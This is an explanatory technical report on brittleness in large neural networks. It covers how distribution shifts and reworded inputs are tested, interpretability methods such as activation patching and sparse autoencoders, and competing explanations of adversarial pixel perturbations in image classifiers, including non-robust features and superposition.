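# Brittleness in large neural networks: how failures are diagnosed and how internal causes are located

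## What brittleness is and how it is studied from outside and inside

Brittleness is the tendency of a machine-learning model to perform well on familiar inputs but fail when the input changes in a way that should not affect the right answer, or in a way that a competent solver would handle. A classifier is brittle if it recognises a cow in a meadow but misses the same cow on a beach. So is a language model that solves a word problem but gets it wrong once two of the words contain typing errors. This report covers large neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure sets from example data. Nobody writes down the rule that the network computes. Developers measure its accuracy on test data and infer that it has learned the intended rule. For a brittle model, that inference is false over some range of inputs.

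Researchers study brittleness from outside by varying a model's inputs and recording its outputs. This gives them a behavioural diagnosis, which is a description of when the model fails. They study it from inside by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They use these to try to identify the parts of the model whose activity causes the failure, which is called localisation.

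### Three kinds of failing input

The usual formal account compares two probability distributions, one for the training data and one for the data the model is later used on. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, classifies the differences between them by what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct output stays the same. In label shift, the mix of correct outputs changes. In concept shift, the relation itself changes, so an answer that used to be correct can become wrong. A model that fails under concept shift is out of date rather than brittle. Covariate shift is the central case here because the correct output for any given input does not change.

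Natural distribution shift is covariate shift that nobody introduced deliberately. *MVC-Bench* (2026) gives examples from medicine, where such shifts are common: retinal photographs vary with the camera and clinic, tissue slides with the stain, and chest X-rays with the hospital's patients. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data. Such inputs do not always cause failures. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), Guan and Zhou monitored a tumour classifier and found that detectable changes in the input images did not always come with a loss of accuracy. Adding a signal based on the model's confidence made their monitoring more reliable.

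In controlled rewording, an experimenter deliberately changes the input while keeping the right answer the same, which requires a rule for deciding when the answer stays the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as meaning-preserving if it leaves the expected answer alone and removes nothing that a reader needs to reach it. The study applied typing errors, split words, extra spaces, padding characters, irrelevant personas and paraphrases to standard question sets. A language model judged samples of every type of change, and three experts also labelled samples of the riskiest types; 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. The table gives the largest loss of accuracy within each group of changes, in per cent, averaged over six multiple-choice sets.

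| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

Padding lowers the small Llama model's score sharply and the two commercial models' scores very little, while typing errors and spacing changes lower every model's score. Both commercial models have since had successors. The near-zero losses for paraphrase may understate the effect, because another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier. The figures are also for the worst change in each group, and average effects are smaller. *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates such changes, lists mean losses of 2.30 percentage points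 for realistic typing errors and 0.34 for extra spaces over 1,172 questions.

A model is also brittle if it keeps its old answer when a small edit should change it, because it has missed something that a competent solver would notice. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes counterfactual examples that test for this, such as a chart with a changed number, and models often fail them.

The third kind of failing input is the adversarial input, which someone finds by deliberately searching for an input that makes the model fail. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes this kind by intent, since the departure from the training data is designed. A successful search proves that a failing input exists, but does not show how often ordinary users will meet one. An unrestricted search may also return an input that no user would ever submit. *CoDA* (2026) addresses this second problem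 by limiting the search to changes that could plausibly arise as a hospital acquires, reconstructs and transmits a medical image. Combinations of these changes exposed failures that tests of one stage at a time often miss.

### Tests from outside

A useful outside test starts with an explicit expectation that the model could violate. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this expectation a "contract" and uses "stress tests" for evaluations designed to falsify it.

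The most direct test uses matched pairs, each consisting of a base input and a version with one change. If the change should not affect the answer, any disagreement within the pair is a failure, and the experimenter knows which change caused it. Romanou and colleagues extend this test to many versions of each question and derive a brittleness score. Let Y be 1 when the model answers a question correctly in a given wording and 0 otherwise. The variance of Y over all questions and wordings is the sum of the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder, and the average variance within questions, which arises because the wording matters. The score is the average within-question variance divided by the total variance.

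The score can distinguish between models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models each have an accuracy of 50%. If one answers half of the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none, its score is 0. If the other answers every question correctly in exactly half of its wordings, its score is 1. For the real models, the score reached about one half. Romanou and colleagues treat it as an upper bound because they ran each wording only once, so random variation in the model's output also counts towards the score.

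A shifted test set measures how much a whole class of changes lowers a model's performance on average, whereas matched pairs isolate one change. D'Amour and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. It scored 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs, and 25.9% on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

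Random sampling can miss a failure entirely, which is why researchers search for failures deliberately. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to sort lists of distinct whole numbers. Some networks sorted random lists perfectly but could not sort a shuffled run of consecutive integers. In one set-up, with 32 numbers drawn from 1 to 512, only 481 of the more than 10^50 possible selections are consecutive runs, so a random test would almost certainly not include one.

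Experimenters can diagnose failures by grouping them by task, type of damage or kind of person in the data. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) evaluated medical image models on degraded images. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at answering questions about the images fell by 36.1 points from 67.0%, while every model's captioning scores hardly changed. D'Amour and colleagues split the test results of ten skin-condition classifiers by skin type and found that the classifiers differed from one another more within some types than overall. Such differences need to be checked against chance when groups are small. For one skin type, the spread looked larger than chance (p = 0.03), but for another with an apparently wide spread, sampling noise could explain it (p = 0.29).

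### Why an exact diagnosis leaves the cause open

A training procedure can return many different networks that do equally well on familiar data, which D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. They trained ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of accuracy across the fifty networks was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on pixelated ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. They conclude that the networks process images in different ways that the ordinary test cannot detect.

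Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks to sort lists of 16 numbers until their accuracy was perfect. Each network had two attention layers, which move information between positions in the list. When the researchers removed the second layer, some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to about zero. The networks had therefore reached the same scores through two different mechanisms. On longer lists, only the networks that used both layers kept sorting almost perfectly. Longer lists drawn from the same range contain more numbers that are close in value, and the networks that relied on one layer handle such numbers badly.

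Even a precise behavioural diagnosis, such as "fails on runs of consecutive integers", fits at least two causes: the attention layer may spread over too many candidates for the next number, or the later stages may choose badly among good candidates. Measurements inside the networks support the first cause. At the training length, the attention layer that a single-stage network relies on gives noticeable weight to about 3.6 numbers on average, against about 1.5 in networks that use both layers. How the later stages choose among the candidates remains a hypothesis. One also cannot infer robustness from the number of stages, because when Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks to find the smallest number in a list, the single-stage solutions handled longer lists better.

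A clever enough outside test can separate the mechanisms in that example, but *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs a case in which no outside test can. Its two small systems, one with feedback among four noisy units and the other a simple chain, have the same output probabilities for every input at the moment of response. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four trials. But when several units are hidden, even recordings of unlimited length can leave some of the mechanism undetermined.

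### The parts of a transformer

Most of the language models in later sections are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), and each block adds its output to the running vector, which is called the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing these models, stresses that the final vector is therefore a sum, leaving aside some rescaling steps, so researchers can ask how much each block contributed to it.

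An attention block consists of several attention heads. At each position in the text, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and each earlier one, then adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the residual stream. Heads thus move information between tokens. An MLP block works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector scaled by its response. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The lead of one candidate answer over another is the difference between their logits. A lead of d makes the first answer e^d times as probable as the second.

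Heads and neurons can be examined separately, but they are awkward units of explanation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) review evidence that single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things. One reason is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

### Methods that read activations

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) rank evidence about a network's internals on a ladder from causal inference. At the bottom, observation shows only that an activation and a behaviour occur together. Above that, changing the activation and watching the output shows an effect, for the inputs tested and the change made. Higher still are claims about what one particular input would have produced under a change that nobody made, which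 mostly cannot yet be verified. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method had established.

Probes give the weakest evidence about internal causes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. If a probe on some layer predicts with high accuracy whether a model will refuse a request, that layer contains information about the refusal. But the information may be a by-product of an earlier computation that causes the refusal by another route, and altering it might change nothing. Probes take little enough compute to run on every layer, so they are useful for identifying candidate causes.

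The logit lens needs no training. Researchers take the residual stream at an intermediate layer and apply the matrix that normally converts the final state into logits. The top-scoring tokens indicate what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. Zhang and colleagues recount that the method, applied to a multilingual model, found English words in the middle layers even when the text was in another language. The method relies on intermediate and final layers encoding information in the same way, which is only approximately true. Because researchers don't change anything in the network, the evidence is again correlational.

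A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to represent activations using a few features from a large set. The set usually has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions. Training penalises both the error in reconstructing the original activations and the total activity of the features, so only a few features are active on each input. A feature that is active on passages about food and raises the logits of food words might be labelled "food". Joshi and colleagues object that many different sets of features can satisfy the training goal about equally well, so the label shows an association but does not establish that the network computes with that concept. To get causal evidence, researchers have to switch the feature off or turn it up and measure the output.

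### Methods that change activations

Ablation replaces a component's output to remove its contribution, then measures how the network's output changes. Zero ablation substitutes zeros, which the component may never produce in normal use, so the damage may partly reflect an unusual internal state. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average over many inputs. Resample ablation substitutes its value on another input, which keeps the network closer to states it normally enters. All three give causal evidence of how much replacing the component in that way changes the output on the tested inputs.

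Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved value. The researcher then checks how far the output has moved from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for every component shows where the model handles the difference between the two prompts, but not where it handles what they share, such as the fact that both ask for a location.

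For brittleness the natural pair is a clean input that the model answers correctly and an altered one that it gets wrong. Take invented numbers. On the clean input the correct answer leads the wrong one by 4.0 logits. On the altered input its lead is −1.0, so the model prefers the wrong answer. A researcher now runs the altered input again, overwrites the output of one attention head with its value from the clean run, and finds a lead of 3.0. The patch has recovered 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0 logits out of a gap of 4.0 − (−1.0) = 5.0, and the recovered share is

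(3.0 − (−1.0)) / (4.0 − (−1.0)) = 4.0 / 5.0 = 0.8.

A share of 0 would mean that the patch changed nothing, and a share of 1 would mean that it restored the whole lead. The share depends on the unit of measurement. If only these two answers were possible, the correct one would have a probability of 98.2% on the clean input, 26.9% on the altered input and 95.3% after the patch. Calculated from these probabilities, the share would be 0.96. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add to it directly, whereas the same change in a logit can move a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that push towards the wrong answer.

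The 0.8 shows that the head's clean value was enough to restore most of the correct behaviour, but not that the model needs this head. Testing that requires a patch in the opposite direction, from the altered run into the clean one. If that patch lowers the lead only from 4.0 to 3.5, a tenth of the gap, some other component must be able to supply what the head supplies. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such arrangements to logic gates. In an OR gate, either of two components suffices, so restoring one repairs the output and damaging one does little. In an AND gate, both are necessary, so damaging either breaks the output and restoring only one achieves nothing. Researchers who patch in only one direction will therefore miss some of the components involved. Joshi and colleagues recommend patching in both directions, but hold that even this does not prove a component is necessary.

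Patching each component requires a separate run, so the compute needed grows with the number of components. Researchers often use gradients to estimate how sensitive the output is to each component, then patch only the components with the highest estimates.

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of one behaviour. To test it, they replace the activity of everything outside the circuit and measure how well the behaviour is preserved, which gives a faithfulness score. Because the test intervenes on the network, it provides causal evidence, but only for the prompts tested, and another circuit in the same network might also pass. Each of these methods can point to the wrong component.

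### Transferable concepts and memorised examples

The cause located inside a network may be a general rule or a stored answer, and the two lead to different expectations about new inputs. For example, a model that correctly says 4 July 1776 was a Thursday may compute weekdays from dates, or it may reproduce a fact that appeared many times in its training data, and its answer would be the same either way.

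Researchers test models on held-out inputs, such as questions about dates they know to be absent from the training data. A model that relies on stored answers should do no better than guessing. Components can be tested the same way. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) re-examined the attention heads behind a name-completion task after replacing the places and objects in the prompts with new ones. The correct name led by 3.47 logits, compared with 3.73 with the original words, and restoring the most important head had almost the same effect (1.07, compared with 1.02). Those heads therefore do not depend on the particular words. The task did not change, however, so the result doesn't show whether the heads contribute to other tasks.

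One way to test a claim about an internal representation is to check whether it transfers to a new task. If the model has an internal representation of weekdays, the components that carry it should also matter when the model plans a weekly meeting or finds the first Sunday of a month, and patching them should change those answers predictably. A probe that finds weekdays in the activations for both tasks would be weaker evidence, for the reasons given above.

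In selective removal, researchers ablate a component and check what the model can no longer do. If the model gets the weekday wrong only for 4 July 1776 and still gets neighbouring dates right, the component held something specific to that example. If every weekday calculation fails, the component served a general computation. If the model also stops writing grammatical sentences, the ablation was too crude to support either conclusion.

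An internal representation is a transferable concept if it works on held-out inputs, if it contributes to tasks other than the one in which researchers found it, and if removing it impairs all of those tasks. A memorised example produces an output that depends on particular training items, does not extend to new inputs of the same kind, and can disappear while related abilities remain. A real component may pass one test and fail another, in which case the mixed result is the finding to report.

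### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to every case in the following sections. What fails, on which inputs, and how much worse is the result than on comparable inputs that work? What internal cause did researchers propose, and how precisely did they locate it? Did they test the proposal only by reading activations or also by changing them, and did they try inputs other than the ones that suggested it? When someone acted on the proposed cause, did the failure go away, and did the model get worse at anything else?

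## Small pixel changes that fool image classifiers

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks the same to a person. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported this in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014). In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint, noise-like pattern to a picture of a panda, and a network confidently labelled the result a gibbon. Researchers call such a pattern an adversarial perturbation.

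### Attacks and adversarial training

Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and y its correct label. The loss L(x, y) is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that does the most damage within a fixed budget ε:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The size ‖δ‖ is usually measured by either the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L∞ budget of 2/255 lets each pixel value change by at most two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, calculates how the loss responds to each pixel, changes the image slightly to raise the loss, moves the image back inside the budget if the total change exceeds it, and repeats.

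Networks given only ordinary training are still very easy to attack. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their best version classified 89.1% of ordinary test images correctly. Its accuracy was 77.2% on images with blur, noise or simulated weather, but an attack with a budget of 2/255 cut it to 13.8%, even though the attack changed the images far less visibly. According to earlier work they review, making networks larger helps only a little.

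The main defence is adversarial training. At each step of training, developers attack the current images and train the network to give the correct labels for the attacked copies. In symbols, they choose the weights θ to minimise the average worst case:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_θ(x + δ, y) ].

Adversarial training needs much more computation than ordinary training and lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and it protects largely against the type of attack used in training. It also adjusts the whole network without identifying what was wrong with it. The two most discussed explanations in recent work are that the vulnerability comes from the training data and that it comes from the way networks store information.

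### Patterns that predict well and break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they learn faint patterns in ordinary photographs that people don't notice but that predict the label well. Training rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, and an attacker can reverse the faint ones with a tiny change to the pixels.

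They make this precise for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f, in their sense, is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change for each image separately, so that

average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

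A non-robust feature helps identify the correct class on ordinary images, but a small pixel change can make it favour the wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ear shape favours the correct class with an average score of 0.8 and a faint texture does so with 0.3, and that an attacker can lower either score by 0.5. Ear shape would still favour the correct class, at 0.3, but the texture would favour the wrong one, at −0.2. Ordinary training encourages a network to use both features, while adversarial training penalises reliance on the texture.

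To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training data and trained new networks on it. In one experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the original. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was fairly accurate even under attack. When they used an ordinary network to build the images instead, the new network was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness.

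In the other, more surprising experiment, they took a training image, say of a dog, and perturbed it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat" and added it to a new training set, in which every label looked wrong to a person. In one version they picked the target class at random, and in another they used a fixed rule, such as changing all dogs to cats. They trained new networks only on these images and tested them on clean, correctly labelled photographs. The table gives the new networks' accuracy in per cent.

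| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed towards a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because every visible cue in the training set goes with the wrong label. A network that learned to label dog shapes as cats would misclassify nearly every unperturbed dog photograph. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned mostly from the perturbations, and what it learned must also hold for unperturbed photographs.

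This would also explain why an attack computed on one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by attacks computed on the original network.

### Objections to the mislabelled-image experiment

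Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the perturbations contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. He trained a linear model on only ten features from a simple robust classifier. With the random-class images, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so some of the 63.3% could come from robust features. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the result for Restricted ImageNet.) With the fixed-rule images, it reached 6.81%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% is the more reliable result.

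*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raises an objection about the labels that is harder to dismiss. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it label all 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, without changing any pixels. A new network trained on these errors alone reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. The wrong labels carried information about how the first network classifies, which the new network could partly recover. Wallace regards the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues as another case of this effect, known as distillation. Ilyas and colleagues replied that what passes between the networks must be useful features, since the second network does well on real photographs and can have a different design from the first. That reply seems right, but Wallace's result shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without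 any perturbation, so success at learning from them is weak evidence about perturbations in particular.

Some attacks carry no useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for perturbations that fool one network but not ten others of the same design. Under an L∞ budget, these perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time. They fooled a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. A new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing about the real classes, scoring 2.5% on clean images, compared with 23.7% after training on standard attacks. This result is also evidence against Wallace's objection, because the labels on these images also agree with the original network, yet the new network did not recover the original network's abilities.

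Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features, distinguishing nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones. A simple rule solves it and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He mislabeled a tenth of the training images and trained a network until it fitted almost all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped the network's answer on almost every test image. Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results and said they had never claimed that non-robust features were the only cause of such failures.

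*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how general the useful patterns found in 2019 are. It compares ordinary supervised training, which uses labels, with three kinds of self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled images. Under self-supervised training, robust features did nearly as well as natural images, but non-robust features were hardly usable. Attacks made against networks trained one way also rarely worked on networks trained another way. The patterns found in 2019 may therefore be shortcuts for one way of learning from images rather than general facts about what the images show.

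Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data, which gives good causal evidence that the data matter. But none of this evidence locates anything inside a network, since two networks could use the same faint texture and store it quite differently.

### How overlapping features let small changes add up

The second account starts with how a network stores features. Here, a "feature" is a property that the network represents as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with two neurons can represent two features at right angles, so that changing one doesn't affect the other. If it represents a third, at least two of the directions must overlap. A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles, so superposition, which means representing more features than there are neurons, always involves overlap.

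Write the layer's activations as a sum h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ, which gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over every other feature i.

The first term is the value the network needs. The sum is interference from other features that point partly in the same direction.

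Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs because features are sparse, meaning that most of the aᵢ are zero for any one image. Networks can also filter out the remaining interference by adding a negative number, the bias, to the reading and then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose 100 other features each overlap the target feature by 0.1 and the bias is −0.3. An ordinary image in which two of them are fully present produces interference of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The bias lowers the reading to −0.1, the ReLU replaces it with zero, and the network correctly treats the target as absent.

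Now an attacker nudges all 100 features by 0.05 each, choosing every nudge to push the same way. The target reading shifts by

100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5.

This exceeds the bias by 0.2, so the network registers a feature that is not in the image, although no single nudge contributed more than 0.005. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the same thing can happen again at the next layer, because the false reading becomes part of that layer's input.

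The attacker's gain depends on how the size of the change is limited. If each nudge is capped at 0.05, pushing the target directly would have shifted it by only 0.05, a tenth as much as the 100 nudges did. If the cap is on total L2 length, the 100 nudges use √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5, and a direct change of that length would also have shifted the target by 0.5. But then the target would really have been present in the input, and detecting it would have been correct. Superposition matters because it lets changes to irrelevant features produce a wrong answer.

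The two accounts disagree about what makes a feature brittle. Ilyas and colleagues say it depends on the pattern in the image and how much the attacker is allowed to change the image. Stevinson and colleagues say the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and brittle in one where it overlaps them.

### Toy models with adjustable overlap

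Nobody has a full list of the features in a real image classifier, so direct tests use very small networks whose features the experimenter chooses. Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced the standard design in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In their models, vulnerability to small input changes rose more than threefold as superposition formed.

Gorton and Lewis extended this work using networks that compress 100 numbers, one per feature, into 20 hidden dimensions and are trained to reproduce the original 100. The hidden layer is h = Wx, and the output is x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). To measure superposition, they sum the squares of all the weights in W and divide by 20. Each feature the network has learned adds about 1 to the sum, so the result is roughly the number of learned features per hidden dimension, and a value above 1 means superposition. Their attacks could change an input by an L2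 distance of up to a tenth of the average input's L2 norm.

Gorton and Lewis first measured how vulnerability changes with superposition. They could not set superposition directly, so they varied how often each feature is present, from always to one time in ten. Networks represent more features when each is rarer. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation was about 0.99. Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability, but they expect this to hide part of the effect rather than create it, since rarer features leave more of the ReLUs closed to an attack.

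To test the reverse, they trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. With the data held the same, these networks were less vulnerable and represented fewer features per dimension. In the networks they compared closely, features overlapped on average about half as much with adversarial training as without it. The adversarially trained networks were also more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of features must matter as well as their number.

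Stevinson and colleagues ran a stricter test on a classification task. Each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the largest total, so they can recompute the right answer after any attack. They count an attack as successful only if the network's answer changes while the right answer doesn't. The network again compresses its input into a few hidden dimensions, h = Wₑx, and scores class c as w_c·h.

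For this network one can calculate the best attack. A change δ moves the lead of class k over class j by (w_k − w_j)·Wₑδ. For a fixed length of δ, that product is largest when δ points in the direction

Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j).

The attack includes evidence for a third class to the extent that the third class's direction overlaps with the difference between the other two classes' directions. Projected gradient descent found attacks that closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0.

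When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With two hidden dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% at one class per dimension to 11.1% at four classes per dimension. With five hidden dimensions, it fell from 92.0% to 33.5% over the same range. Crowding more classes into each dimension caused most of the drop, but width also had some effect, since the wider network was more accurate under attack at four classes per dimension.

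Experiments on the same models suggest another reason why attacks transfer. When evidence for particular classes tends to appear together, separately trained networks arrange their directions in similar ways. As Stevinson and colleagues strengthened these correlations, the share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5% to 33% and then 98%.

### Evidence from image classifiers

In a real network, Gorton and Lewis could manipulate only robustness. They used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, against attacks of different strengths. They used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy for superposition, reasoning that activations with more superposition should be harder to reconstruct from a few features. At a fixed number of active features, the more robust networks had lower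 errors.

That fits the theory, but the link between reconstruction error and superposition is an assumption. Gorton and Lewis write that they can think of no other change that would lower the error. But adversarial training changes a network in many ways, and simpler or more regular activations might also be easier to reconstruct. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues also object that nobody has tested the possible confounds.

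Gorton and Lewis also counted the active features on clean and attacked images. In the last stage of ResNet18, the average rose from 126 to 351 under projected gradient descent, but only to 128 under a weaker, single-step attack. An attack that works by nudging many features at once should raise the count. The rise could also come from the autoencoder, which has to represent unfamiliar activations with features it learned from clean images.

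A different measure gave a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also trained sparse autoencoders, but they calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity and converted the shares into an effective number of features:

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Two equally active features give F = 2. If one of them accounts for 90% of the activity, F is about 1.4. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition.

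Adversarial training did not always lower the effective number of features, though it should have if superposition causes vulnerability. In small networks trained to separate only two classes, the number as much as doubled. With ten classes it fell by up to 60%. In ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and reduces the number of features when capacity is short. Their estimate depends on the quality of the autoencoder, and they regard it as a proxy for comparing networks rather than a literal count. The results are still hard to reconcile with the claim that robust networks always have less superposition. Until someone applies both measures to the same networks, it remains unclear whether the conflict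 comes from differences between the networks or between the measures.

Stevinson and colleagues avoided autoencoders by looking only at the last step of the classifier, where each class has a known direction. They inserted a narrow layer just before that step and varied its width. If interference shapes the attacks, an attack that turns a truck into a car should also shift the scores of unrelated classes, such as horse and ship, by amounts predictable from the overlaps between class directions. They excluded the two classes directly involved, which would match by construction. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Without the narrow layer, the correlation reached 0.79 when strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) had reduced the number of dimensions the network used.

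Accuracy under attack, however, hardly depended on the layer's width. It was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, while accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the attacks do not merely exploit a general shortage of capacity. The result also limits their own explanation, because widening the layer removed most of the overlap between classes but gave almost no protection. Attacks on the wide networks must therefore mainly exploit something else. That could be superposition in earlier layers, which they did not measure in these networks, or a different weakness.

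### Which features adversarial training discards

The accounts of Ilyas and colleagues and of Gorton and Lewis may describe two stages of one process. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network discard its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition.

Elimadi used the same toy design, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and counted a feature as dropped if its direction in W had a length below 0.01. When all features were equally strong, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary networks did at each of four levels of sparsity. This supports the link between fewer features and less superposition. To find out which features are dropped, Elimadi then strengthened 30 features by multiplying their values by 6.0 and labelled them robust. Elimadi weakened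 the other 70 by multiplying their values by 0.2 and labelled them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels of sparsity, where features were present 12% and 10% of the time.

The match is exact, but the set-up made it very likely. The attack's budget is a tenth of the average input length, and the strong features account for nearly all of that length. In the sparsest data, about three strong features are present at once, each with a value near 5.7, which gives an average length of about 9.4 and a budget of about 0.9. In the least sparse data, the budget is about 1.4. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can move any one weak feature by several times its maximum value, or move all 70 together by 0.11 to 0.16 each.

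A strong feature, when present, has a value of at least 4.7, so the network can set a bias that cancels the whole attack and still detect the feature. For a weak feature, any bias large enough to cancel a concentrated attack also cancels the feature. Ignoring a weak feature also adds a squared error of at most 0.2² = 0.04, compared with up to 36 for a strong one. Given these numbers, it is unsurprising that the network dropped the weak features.

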